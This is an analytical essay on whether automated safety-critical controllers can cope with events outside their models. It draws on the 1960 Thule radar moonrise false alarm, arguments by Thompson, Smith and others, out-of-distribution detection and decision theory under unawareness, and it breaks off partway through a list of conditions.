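# Can Automated Systems Handle the Unprecedented? The Limits of Numerical Decision-Making in Safety-Critical Control

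## What the objection says and the terms it needs

An automated control system turns measurements into numbers and follows a procedure, written by engineers or fitted to data, to choose what to do next. Such systems brake cars, shut down reactors, fly aircraft and watch for missile attacks. Since at least the 1980s, critics, several of them computer scientists, have objected that these machines only process numbers and cannot anticipate events outside the description of the world their designers gave them. They conclude that such machines should not control anything on which lives depend. The critics of the 1980s repeatedly cited a false alarm at an American radar station in Greenland.

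### The moonrise at Thule

The station at Thule was the first of three in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which the United States built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its radars swept two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. When something crossed them, computers used its position and speed to work out a trajectory and a rough point of impact, and sent the result to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The planners knew that other things would also return echoes. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

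On 5 October 1960, days after the station began operating, the moon rose into its radar beams. It crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, then the highest. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) puts the reported certainty of an attack at 99.9 percent, a figure absent from Ray's official account. Borning writes that the error occurred because the people who specified the system had not considered the moon.

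Accounts differ on how the staff recognised the false alarm. Ray says the computers never produced any impact predictions, so NORAD treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, agree, and add that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, reached the same conclusion. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives more weight to common sense, saying that the officers conferred and noted that international tension was low, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, which ended when the engineer Brainerd Holmes, roused from bed, heard the signals described by telephone and realised that the pulses had gone to the moon and back in 2.6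 seconds. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that some accounts describe calm checking and others something close to panic. The official histories are probably more reliable on the sequence of events, since they draw on the commands' own records, but the explanations are compatible.

The two facts bear differently on the objection. The missing impact prediction was a fact about the computers' own output, so a programmer could have written a test for it, but the system had no information about where Khrushchev was.

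At least some engineers already knew about radar echoes from the moon, though the event was new to the system. ODDR&E's *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), a review by the Pentagon's research and engineering office, says that such echoes had been remarkable a few years earlier but that the new high-powered transmitters had made them a nuisance that operators had to screen out. Engineers soon devised a permanent filter that kept moon echoes out of the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas set off spurious reports, as did signal generators that the maintenance crews used. Satellites and their fragments caused the next problem, which required a further modification in July 1961.

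### Thompson's argument

Henry Thompson's *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay written in the 1980s with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, turned the incident into a general argument. It argued against proposals to give urgent decisions to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. The proposals covered safety control for nuclear power stations, automatic trains and, most alarmingly, launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles as soon as sensors indicate that the enemy's are in the air. By then both sides had placed missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and only a computer seemed fast enough to judge a warning.

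Thompson concedes that engineers may build hardware that does not break, and that programmers may write software that conforms exactly to its specification, the statement of which situations can arise and what the system should do in each. The problem is that the specification may omit a situation nobody foresaw. For example, a billing program might subtract the units a customer has already paid for from the units used, and send a bill for the rest. A customer who has used nothing more then receives a bill for £0.00, even though the program has followed its rule correctly. Thompson argues that the New York blackout of 1965 happened for the same reason, because every computer on the grid worked to specification but the specification did not allow for the particular combination of generator problems that occurred.

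A bill for £0.00 does little harm, and somebody corrects the program. Thompson argues that such errors become dangerous when two conditions hold. First, situations are so complex and dependent on context that nobody can list them all. Second, engineers cannot rely on the ordinary cycle of use, failure and repair, because the first failure is already a meltdown or a missile launch. Simulation cannot replace that experience, because engineers build it from the same incomplete specification. The essay says we cannot have reliable automatic safety control for reactors or reliable launch on warning: "Not now, not in five years, not ever." Thompson concludes that where both conditions hold, a human being has to supervise the machine, and that nobody should deploy it where no human being can supervise it in time.

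The record at Thule supports part of this. Each new source of false echoes posed much the same problem as the moonrise and needed its own repair. But the repairs were possible because people had to judge an alarm before any missiles were launched, so the station never met the condition of having no second chance.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Thompson treats "infallible" and "reliable" as the same, but an incomplete specification shows only that a system will sometimes go wrong, not how often. The demand that designers list every circumstance in advance is too strong as well. The billing program correctly bills amounts that no customer has ever owed before, because a rule of subtraction covers numbers that nobody listed. Supervision helps only if the supervisors do better than the machine, and Smith, who closes with the same line about another moonrise, holds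 that incomplete models limit people and computers alike. Automatic systems have shut down reactors for decades, so "not ever" can be checked against experience.

### Three claims

It helps to take the objection apart, because the evidence for one piece of it is often no evidence for another. The critics are asserting that:

1. computers handle only numbers;
2. computers cannot deal with what their model omits;
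3. computers should therefore not have unsupervised control where safety is at stake.

It is roughly true that computers handle only numbers, but whether this matters is open to dispute. A programmer could have encoded Khrushchev's location as easily as the bearing of an echo. The difficulty at Thule was that nobody had thought his location relevant.

The claim about omissions depends on what "model" and "deal with" mean. A model here is the simplified description of the world, in chosen variables, on which a system bases its decisions. To "deal with" an unforeseen event can mean to respond correctly, to notice that something is wrong, or merely to do no harm. A household fuse has no model of the faults that might overload a circuit, but it protects the house by melting whenever the current gets too high. A system can therefore respond safely to an event its model omits, provided that a safe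 response exists. A missile force in peacetime has a safe response, which is not to fire. But for a car in a tunnel with smoke behind it, stopping may be wrong.

The conclusion that automated systems should not be given control is a practical judgement, and it needs further premises about how often unforeseen events occur, how much damage a wrong response does, and who or what would otherwise be in charge. A controller that handles surprises badly might still cause fewer deaths than a human driver, who may also fall asleep. But if a warning system's one error would start a war, the system might be intolerable even with a perfect record on ordinary days.

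### How a numerical controller works

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Deciding involves predicting the result of each possible action and scoring those results.

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Its radar sends out a pulse and receives an echo a third of a microsecond later. This delay is the sensor reading. The controller uses this and later readings to compute a state estimate, which is its best description of the present situation. Here, the estimate is that a stationary object is 50 metres ahead, and that it is a stopped vehicle with probability 0.9 or a harmless scrap of foil with probability 0.1. These two possibilities make up the controller's state space, the list of possible situations to which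 a decision rule assigns probabilities.

Next come the predicted outcomes. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres, well short of the object. If it keeps its speed, it reaches the object in two and a half seconds. Suppose the designers have set the cost of hitting a vehicle at 1,000, the cost of an emergency stop at 5, and the cost of driving over foil at 0. The score of an action a is its expected cost:

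expected cost of a = sum, over every situation s on the list, of P(s) × C(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability of the situation and C(a, s) is the cost of taking the action in it. Keeping speed scores 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900. Braking scores 5 in either case. The controller picks the lower number, sends a command to the brakes, and begins again with fresh readings.

If the object on the road is a fallen power cable, the list has no entry for it, but the probabilities of "vehicle" and "foil" still have to add up to one. A faint echo might produce an estimate of 99.9 percent foil. Keeping speed would then have an expected loss of only 1, compared with 5 for braking, so the car would drive into the cable. The arithmetic is correct, but the probabilities only compare the entries on the list with one another. They don't show whether the list is complete, even when a warning system is reported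 to be 99.9 percent certain.

Not every controller goes through all of these steps. In a rule-based controller, engineers write the rules themselves, for instance that the car should brake whenever it is less than three seconds from an obstacle. Such a rule doesn't explicitly include the probabilities of different outcomes or how bad they would be, but the engineers had to weigh both when they chose three seconds. To build a learned component, developers collect examples, such as correctly labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts many numerical parameters until the component's outputs match the labels. Many systems combine the two, using a learned component to recognise objects in camera images and a written rule to decide when to brake.

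The difference between written rules and learned components matters to the objection because omissions are harder to find in a learned component. A reader can go through written rules and find that none mentions the moon, but nobody can read the parameters of a large learned component that way. Its omissions depend on which examples the developers happened to collect and what the component learned from them. Thompson was writing about written rules, and "correct software" is harder to define for a learned component, because developers turn to learning largely where they cannot write a full specification of, say, what a pedestrian looks like.

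### Three kinds of unprecedented event

An ordinary set of traffic lights can meet all three kinds. A metal detector under the road senses waiting cars, and a timer gives crossing traffic long enough to clear the junction.

A new combination is an event made up of conditions that the system can represent but has never handled together. For example, a fire engine might request priority just as a pedestrian presses the button and a nearby level crossing closes. The controller has an input for each of these, but no one has seen how it responds to all three at once.

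Smith once watched a tractor cross a junction so slowly that the lights for the cross traffic turned green when it was halfway over. This is an example of a new range, which is an event that the system's variables can express, but with a value far from any the designers built the system to handle. Here the variable is the time a vehicle needs to cross.

Smith's other example is the bicycle, which often contains too little iron to trigger the detector. The detector then gives the same reading for a waiting cyclist as for an empty lane, and adjusting the timer cannot separate the two cases. An event is of a new kind when it calls for a distinction that the system's variables cannot express.

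Thompson's cases, which the essay treats alike, fall into different classes under this division. The program already had the number of unbilled units, and zero is a valid value for it, so the £0.00 bill is a case of new range, which one extra test fixes. The blackout, as Thompson tells it, was a new combination. The moonrise was a new kind, at least given the data available, because, according to Time, the echoes looked on the screens just as echoes from much nearer missiles might have.

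The classification always depends on the particular system. Had the radar's designers recorded the full delay of every echo, 2.6 seconds would have been an extreme value of an existing variable, and the same moonrise would have counted as a new range. It is also not enough for a sensor to register something, because the part of the system that makes the decision may have no category for it. A camera can capture a sharp picture of an overturned boat on a motorway while the route planner has only the categories "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "clear road".

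### Operating conditions and training data

An automated system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which it is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather, and speeds. Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the safety guarantees hold outside the ODD. They give the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese road sign.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or process than the training data. The limits of the training distribution differ from those of the ODD. People define the ODD in writing, while the distribution is a property of the data that developers can usually only estimate. A rare European road sign with only a handful of training images lies within the conditions the car was designed for, but the learned component may never have learned to recognize it. Hodge and colleagues count such gaps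 as OOD for the component though inside the ODD.

A common case is a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The distribution of the inputs, p(x), has changed, while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), has stayed the same. For example, the correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, although the pixels differ. More rain or fog than the designers anticipated has a similar effect. Both are roughly what a new range means for a learned component. A new kind can be worse, because the correct label may not be among those the component can produce.

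OOD generalisation and OOD detection are easily confused, but a system can have either without the other. OOD generalisation is performing correctly on out-of-distribution data, as when the vision system still finds the pedestrian at night. OOD detection is recognising that an input is out-of-distribution, whether or not the system can handle it. For example, the system detects that the night images are unlike its training images, and the car slows down or hands over to a driver. Borning complained in 1987 that computer systems typically give no sign when events have exceeded the limits of their capabilities, and OOD detection is an attempt to provide that sign. It can work only if the difference appears in the data. At the traffic lights, no detector could pick out the cyclist from the metal reading alone, because an empty lane produces the same reading.

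## Philosophical arguments that computation cannot reach the unforeseen

Thompson reasoned from cases such as the blackout and the £0.00 bill. Other critics have tried to show from the nature of computation that no computer, however well built, can deal with events outside its model. If one of these arguments succeeded, a good safety record would show only that a machine had been lucky so far.

### Lovelace, Turing and the proofs of 2026

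In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed in the 1830s but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark can be read as an argument about unforeseen events. If a computer does only what people order it to do, and people can order only what they know how to do, then a computer cannot handle a situation its programmers did not know how to handle.

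But a person can tell a computer to search for the factors of a large number without knowing what they are. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) reported that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that would follow from his instructions. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us are assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

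Surprise alone is a weak reply, since it may show only that the programmer did too little calculation, and it is undesirable in a reactor controller. Turing's proposal for a learning machine is a better one. He suggested writing a simple "child" program, rather than one that simulates an adult mind, and educating it with rewards and punishments. The teacher would know little of what went on inside, and the machine's later behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its original instructions. People could therefore order the machine to learn without knowing what it would learn.

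In 2026 AI systems solved several previously unsolved mathematical problems. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In September, as Quanta Magazine reported, 10,000 autonomous AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up". A language model also found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, which according to Quanta Magazine mathematicians had been seeking since 1947.

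In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a certain logic problem grows exponentially with its size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. Six papers dated 4 December disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result is also proved in Lean.

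These results refute the strong form of Lovelace's remark, because people knew how to order a machine to search for these proofs without knowing how to order the proofs themselves. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes one such search, in which an AI system solved a problem Yuen had worked on. Yuen had proved a weaker theorem in 2016 and left the stronger one open. An earlier model, GPT 5.5, had made little progress on it a month before the AI system solved it. The new proof begins where Yuen's earlier paper stopped, but uses further techniques to get past the limits of that paper's strategy.

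The clearest evidence of originality here concerns new combinations of methods that were already available in a form the system could represent. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says of the result on Erdős's problem that the tools were familiar and only their use in this area seemed new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model had not invented "something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Another Scientific American report describes an AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them.

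### Proofs, models and the world

Safety control also differs from mathematics because it depends on how well a model fits the world. Smith described this problem in 1985 for program verification, in which computer scientists prove that a program satisfies its specification. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, but the finished system acts on the world. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the model fits the world, and Smith says that we have no theory of that relationship.

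Suppose a specification requires a program to take a number C and produce two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the specification allowed 1. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith proposes calling such proofs demonstrations of "relative consistency", because they show only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

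1 and 14 is obviously the wrong answer, but omissions about physical objects can be harder to spot. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees. Nobody would think to write that the refrigerator must not fling projectiles when the door opens, or that the temperature requirement lapses if the owner puts a running toaster inside. Readers fill these gaps with common sense, which Smith thought programs lacked.

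Smith makes an exception for mathematics, because its subject matter is, roughly, models themselves. No property of real spheres that the definitions left out can invalidate a Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres. Lean's checker guarantees the proof of the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement matches the question they had in mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that the published result was narrower than the company's announcement had suggested.

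A control room has nothing like a proof checker. A mathematical system can make thousands of wrong attempts and lose only computing time, because the checker rejects them before anyone relies on them. The mathematical problem also stays the same while the system works. Formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, according to The Next Web, whereas the car approaching a stationary object at 20 metres per second has two and a half seconds. Its computer can check a decision against the sensor readings and the model, but it cannot check beforehand that these include everything relevant on the road. The mathematical results therefore refute a claim about what computation can produce, but they are poor evidence that a controller will respond well to an emergency.

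Smith is right that we can't prove a model fits the world, but the model may still fit well, and engineers have other ways to find out. Smith describes a robot that builds an internal model of a wheel on a conveyor belt and reaches for it. Cameras or force sensors then show whether the wheel was where the model placed it. Smith adds that programs usually win acceptance through a long period of reliable use. Both kinds of evidence require that early mistakes be survivable, a condition Thompson thought reactors and missile forces could not meet.

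Smith's argument also applies to people, because all thinking, Smith holds, must be partial: a mind that ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. Requiring a person to decide within seconds whether to launch missiles should worry us for much the same reasons as letting a computer decide. Smith suggests treaties that slow the weapons down. But Smith does see a difference in responsibility. We expect a soldier to recognise when an order no longer fits the situation, and we punish one who follows orders to murder civilians. In 1985 nobody knew how to build a machine with that kind of judgement, though Smith did not argue that it was impossible in principle.

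### The engine block and the coconut

The biologists and computer scientists behind the next argument do claim impossibility. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present for its goals. An engine block is made to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument runs as follows:

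1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
2. An algorithm works by deduction from an ontology, a stock of objects, properties and relations fixed beforehand.
3. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that its ontology does not already contain, at least by implication.
4. Organisms do find such uses.
5. Some of what organisms do is therefore beyond any algorithm.

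The fact that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block does not establish that no algorithm can find them. A short program can print every string of the 26 letters and the space, in order of length, without end. Nobody could finish listing its output, but any use of an engine block that someone could describe in ordinary English words will eventually appear in it, including "hit the nut on the block". A program can therefore generate items that its programmer never listed or thought of.

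Roli and colleagues would reply that this is only recombination. They compare a computer program to a world of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, but only those the bricks allow. The letters also limit which strings the program can print, but those strings include every describable use. The program's defect is that it cannot pick out the useful ones. There are 27²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁴, strings as long as the one about the nut, almost all of them gibberish, and printing them at a billion a second would take roughly 700 million billion years.

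A program that can test its suggestions may still take a long time to find one that works. Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it has no indication that this discovery matters and that moving to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, and none of them brings measurable progress, the robot depends on "blind luck over some unknown time scale". This difficulty is serious and might be decisive in an emergency, but it concerns how long the search takes and doesn't show that an algorithm can't find the solution.

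The robot could also find the new use without relying on luck. Roli and colleagues accept that a program can do this if it is told that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They do not count this as discovering a new use, because the ontology already implied the answer. But the programmer may have entered those facts for other purposes. A program that stored the shape, weight and hardness of everything in a garage could work out that an engine block would crack a coconut and hold down papers, even though neither use follows from the other. The nutcracker is a new combination for that program. It would be a new kind if the description omitted hardness, because the program would then need some way to obtain that property.

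A proof that something is uncomputable also needs a precise statement of the task. In the halting problem, the standard example, the task is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Each case has a definite answer, and Turing proved that no algorithm gets every case right. According to Roli and colleagues, the uses of an engine block have no precise definition, so it isn't clear what function their argument shows to be uncomputable.

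Roli and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. Andrew Wiles described the search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a dark room until one finds the light switch, and they say that the insight at that moment is not algorithmic. The proofs that automated systems produced in 2026 make this claim hard to maintain. Even if the systems only mimicked insight, they could produce correct new proofs, which is the ability that mattered for the argument.

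Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, restates the point in terms of frames, or ways of representing a situation. Jaeger argues that an algorithm operates in a "small world" where everything is already well defined, and that it cannot switch frames because its whole digital ontology is its only frame. But a program can hold several representations of a problem and switch between them. If we count everything a program could ever represent as one frame, then it cannot leave that frame, but by the same definition a human brain could not leave its frame either.

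Roli and colleagues also argue that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep themselves alive, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Even if this is right, it matters little for a reactor controller, whose designers supply the goal of keeping the core cool. Roli and colleagues themselves say that a machine able to choose its own goals might not be controllable.

### Complex systems and imperfect models

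In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (not the Smith of the verification argument) argue that mathematical limits prevent machines from reaching human-level intelligence. The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport summarizes their reasoning in a critical essay, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). On their account, the only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which is impossible because the brain is a complex system and no mathematical model can predict a complex system adequately.

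Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, among other things, one that loses information when we average its behaviour over time and space, and whose next state depends on more than the last step or two. Their argument concerns safety because the world outside the machine is complex in the same sense. They say that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that we cannot have it where complex systems are involved.

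Rapaport replies that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires the second meaning, but their evidence supports at most the first. They survey existing methods and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as authorities against a breakthrough, but they offer no impossibility proof like the one for the halting problem.

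Rapaport also doubts that anybody needs a perfect model. People drive without one, and make mistakes. Self-driving cars might have fewer of the accidents that people have but introduce some new kinds, and Rapaport thinks the total number of serious accidents is important. On this point, Landgrebe and Smith's argument is no stronger than Thompson's inference from "fallible" to "unreliable".

A more specific argument is that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its results depart exponentially from reality. Suppose a controller's estimate of an object's position is wrong by one millimetre and the error doubles every second. After 10 seconds the error is 2¹⁰ millimetres, or about a metre, and after 20 seconds it is over a kilometre. A plan for the next 20 seconds would be worthless. But if the controller takes a new measurement every second, again accurate to a millimetre,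 the error never exceeds two millimetres. Controllers routinely use such feedback, so they can often manage systems whose distant future nobody can predict.

Feedback corrects only the quantities that the controller measures, and it helps only if there is still time to act on the correction. A new reading every second would not have helped the computers at Thule identify the moon as the source of the echo if the readings lacked the information needed to do so.

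### Reasoning against the data

Learned components raise a different worry, because they get their behaviour from records of the past. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that such systems can only reflect those records. A language model's outputs depend on the statistical patterns in its training data, and what it presents as true depends on how often people have written it. But new knowledge sometimes begins with a belief that goes against the existing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this a "data-belief asymmetry" and conclude that a system tied to past data cannot produce such knowledge.

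They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything people had written by then. It would answer that the sun goes round the earth, because far more texts agreed with Aristotle and Ptolemy than with Galileo. Their other main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird above 50 pounds could fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded. Anyone judging only by past attempts would have expected the Wrights to fail.

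Felin and Sako, in *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (2025), apply the argument to business decisions. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea behind Airbnb, and no data suggested that travellers would stay in strangers' homes. The founders reasoned that a rating system might create the necessary trust, and built a platform that produced the missing data. Felin and Sako call this "counter-to-data" reasoning and say that its steps, imagining alternatives and experimenting, cannot be automated. They also cite evidence that venture capital investors who use AI favour start-ups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to achieve major success.

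The investors' record is evidence of a weakness in prediction from past cases, but it doesn't show that every output of a trained system must resemble its training data. Suppose a program learns from tests at up to 20 metres per second that a car travelling at v metres per second stops in v² ÷ (2 × 8) metres. For 40 metres per second it predicts 100 metres, though nobody has tested the car at that speed. The prediction will be right if the formula still holds at that speed and wrong if, for example, the brakes overheat.

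The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is a more direct counterexample. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that the belief that the conjecture was true had probably limited human progress, but a model trained on human writing found that it was false. The model could go against the prevailing opinion because an argument can be tested regardless of how many people accept its conclusion. Without a telescope, both a model in 1633 and Galileo would have been in a worse position.

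The people in these stories did use data. Felin and Holweg describe how the Wrights studied Otto Lilienthal's records, divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. At Thule, too, the officers who doubted the radar had other evidence, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York. In these cases, people decided that the data in front of them were the wrong data and looked for better ones. Whether a machine can do that depends on its abilities and its access to the world. Felin and Holweg grant in a note that future AI systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe.

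They also admit that they chose the example of flight because the unlikely belief turned out to be right. Most unlikely beliefs turn out to be wrong. An investor can afford many bad bets for one Airbnb because each costs only the money invested, but for a reactor operator, one bad bet can outweigh many good ones. An operator who overrides a correct warning because of a theory about the instruments is also reasoning against the data, so this ability helps in a control room only if people use it at the right times.

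### "Only numbers"

None of these arguments depends on the fact that computers handle numbers, although critics often begin there. Lovelace saw that this fact rules out little. Fuegi and Francis, in *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 'Notes'*, quote her suggestion that the engine might compose elaborate music if people could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form.

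A modern language model works on the same principle. Felin and Holweg show how "The cat sat on the mat" might become the sequence 10, 123, 56, 21, 90, 78, with one number for each word. A photograph becomes a grid of brightness values. A hypothesis can become a formula in Lean, which the computer also stores as numbers, or an entry in a state space with a probability attached. So we can infer very little about what a machine can consider from the fact that it only processes numbers.

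What a program's numbers stand for matters much more than the fact that it processes only numbers. Roli and colleagues reproduce a puzzle from a mathematics department's coffee room in which strings of digits seem to follow some rule of arithmetic. The actual rule is to count the closed loops in the digits' shapes, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. A program that receives an 8 as a quantity has no loops to count unless someone has also given it information about how digits look. A program that receives a picture of the 8 can find the loops, even though the picture is also encoded as numbers.

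Let x and y be two situations, let e(x) and e(y) be all the readings the controller has received in each, and let f be the procedure that turns readings into an action. If e(x) = e(y), then f(e(x)) = f(e(y)). This is why the traffic lights cannot treat Smith's cyclist differently from an empty lane. The same holds whether f consists of written rules or a trained network, and however powerful the computer is. If the procedure includes random choices, each action has the same probability in x as in y.

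The result also applies to a person who sees only the same readings. But a person at the junction can look out of the window, and the staff of a warning station can phone someone. Engineers can also give a machine more sources, such as a camera at the traffic lights. If its designers have allowed for it, the machine may then form a new category from the images and use it in its decisions. Whether a system can revise its encoding therefore depends partly on its software and partly on what it can observe.

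### What survives of each argument

Lovelace's remark holds for a machine that only carries out a known procedure, but not for one that searches or learns. People still have to give such a machine an aim and a test of success. A mathematician can use a proof checker to apply the test, but the designers of a safety system have to decide what counts as safe before they know every situation the system will face.

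Smith's argument still shows that verifying a controller, however carefully, does not prove that its model includes everything that matters. This limit applies to all three kinds of unprecedented event, because a model may omit an interaction, a change at extreme values, or a whole category. The argument does not show how often such omissions cause accidents.

Two problems raised by Roli and colleagues remain. The first is search, since a program can find combinations that nobody listed but may be too slow to be useful. The second is missing distinctions, since a program needs new variables, and sometimes new sensors, to handle a new kind of event. Landgrebe and Smith are right that long forecasts of complex systems are often unreliable, and this counts against any controller that must commit early and cannot correct its course.

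Felin, Holweg and Sako warn that relying on old data can be dangerous when the world has changed. A trained system may extend a pattern correctly into a new range, but it cannot determine from past data alone whether the pattern still holds there. Finding out requires new evidence, and in a safety-critical system there may be no safe way to experiment.

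## Decision theory: choosing when the list of possibilities is incomplete

A controller that cannot experiment safely still has to choose what to do, because leaving a plant running is also a choice. Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule starts from a list of what might happen, so an incomplete list is a problem for the theory as well as for the machines that use it.

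### The plant and the missing entry

The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. This is the sum that the car's controller worked out for the vehicle and the foil, with the cost replaced by a utility U, which counts gains as well as losses:

EU(a) = sum, over every situation s on the list, of P(s) × U(a, s)

Suppose that a controller decides every hour whether a power plant should keep running, and that its designers have listed two situations.

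| Situation | Probability | Continue | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.999 | +10 | 0 |
| Coolant leak | 0.001 | −5,000 | 0 |

Continuing has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.99. Shutting down has 0, so the plant continues.

Now the designers add a catch-all entry for "something not on this list". They give it probability c, guess that continuing would then lose 100,000, and split the remaining probability between the two original entries in the same proportion as before. Continuing is now worth (1 − c) × 4.99 − c × 100,000. This falls to zero when c is 4.99 ÷ 100,004.99, or about 1 in 20,000. If c is higher, the plant should shut down.

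The model cannot supply c. The figure for leaks may come from decades of records on similar pipes, but there are no such records for events nobody has thought of. Leaving out the catch-all amounts to setting c at zero, which is also a guess and probably a bad one.

The example also assumes that shutting down is safe in the unlisted case. Suppose the unlisted event is a swarm of jellyfish that blocks the cooling-water intake. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel keeps giving off heat. If shutting down would also lose 100,000, the catch-all makes no difference and continuing is again the better choice. If it would lose 200,000, a higher c is a reason to keep running. A catch-all therefore favours caution only if some available action stays safe when the designers' model fails.

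### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) explains that Knight recognised two well-founded sources of probability: counting equal cases, as with dice, and observing how often similar events occur. He used "uncertainty" for situations where neither is available and people can only make estimates. In the plant, the leak is a risk if the pipe records are good, while c is a Knightian uncertainty.

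Milton Friedman rejected the distinction. Kay's *Radical uncertainty* quotes his view that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who inferred people's probabilities from the bets they would accept. If you would pay up to 30 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.3. People whose bets fit no consistent set of probabilities are open to a "Dutch book", a series of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

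Kay answers that sensible people turn down most bets and say "I don't know". In a book published in March 2020, he and Mervyn King wrote that we should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how likely one was to break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

Declining to bet is a good policy for an investor, who can keep the money. The plant's controller has no such option, since it is betting whether it continues or shuts down. If it shuts down, Friedman can say that it acts as if c were above 1 in 20,000. That may be true, but Friedman gets the number from the choice, so it is no use to designers who are still trying to make the choice. Friedman's point that every decision implies some probabilities is compatible with Knight's point that those probabilities may have no basis. (Joel Lehman and colleagues have since turned Knight's distinction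 against reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward.)

Svetlova and van Elst distinguish two problems that are often both called "uncertainty". Under ambiguity, people know what might happen but not how probable it is. Under unawareness, their list of what might happen is incomplete. Designers can list a new range, such as a coolant temperature above any on record, or a new combination of faults, even if they have to guess its probability. But the controller's variables provide no way to list a new kind of event.

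### A proof about unawareness

Economists also use state spaces to describe what people know. In the usual model, each state is a complete way the world might be, an event is a set of states, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state the person considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model can describe people who have never thought of a possibility. One of their examples is someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that the driveway is illegal, and doesn't know that they don't know it, because the possibility has never occurred to them.

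Dekel and colleagues set three conditions:

1. People who are unaware of an event do not know that it has occurred, and do not know that they do not know.
2. People never know that they are unaware of a particular event, though they may know that they are unaware of something.
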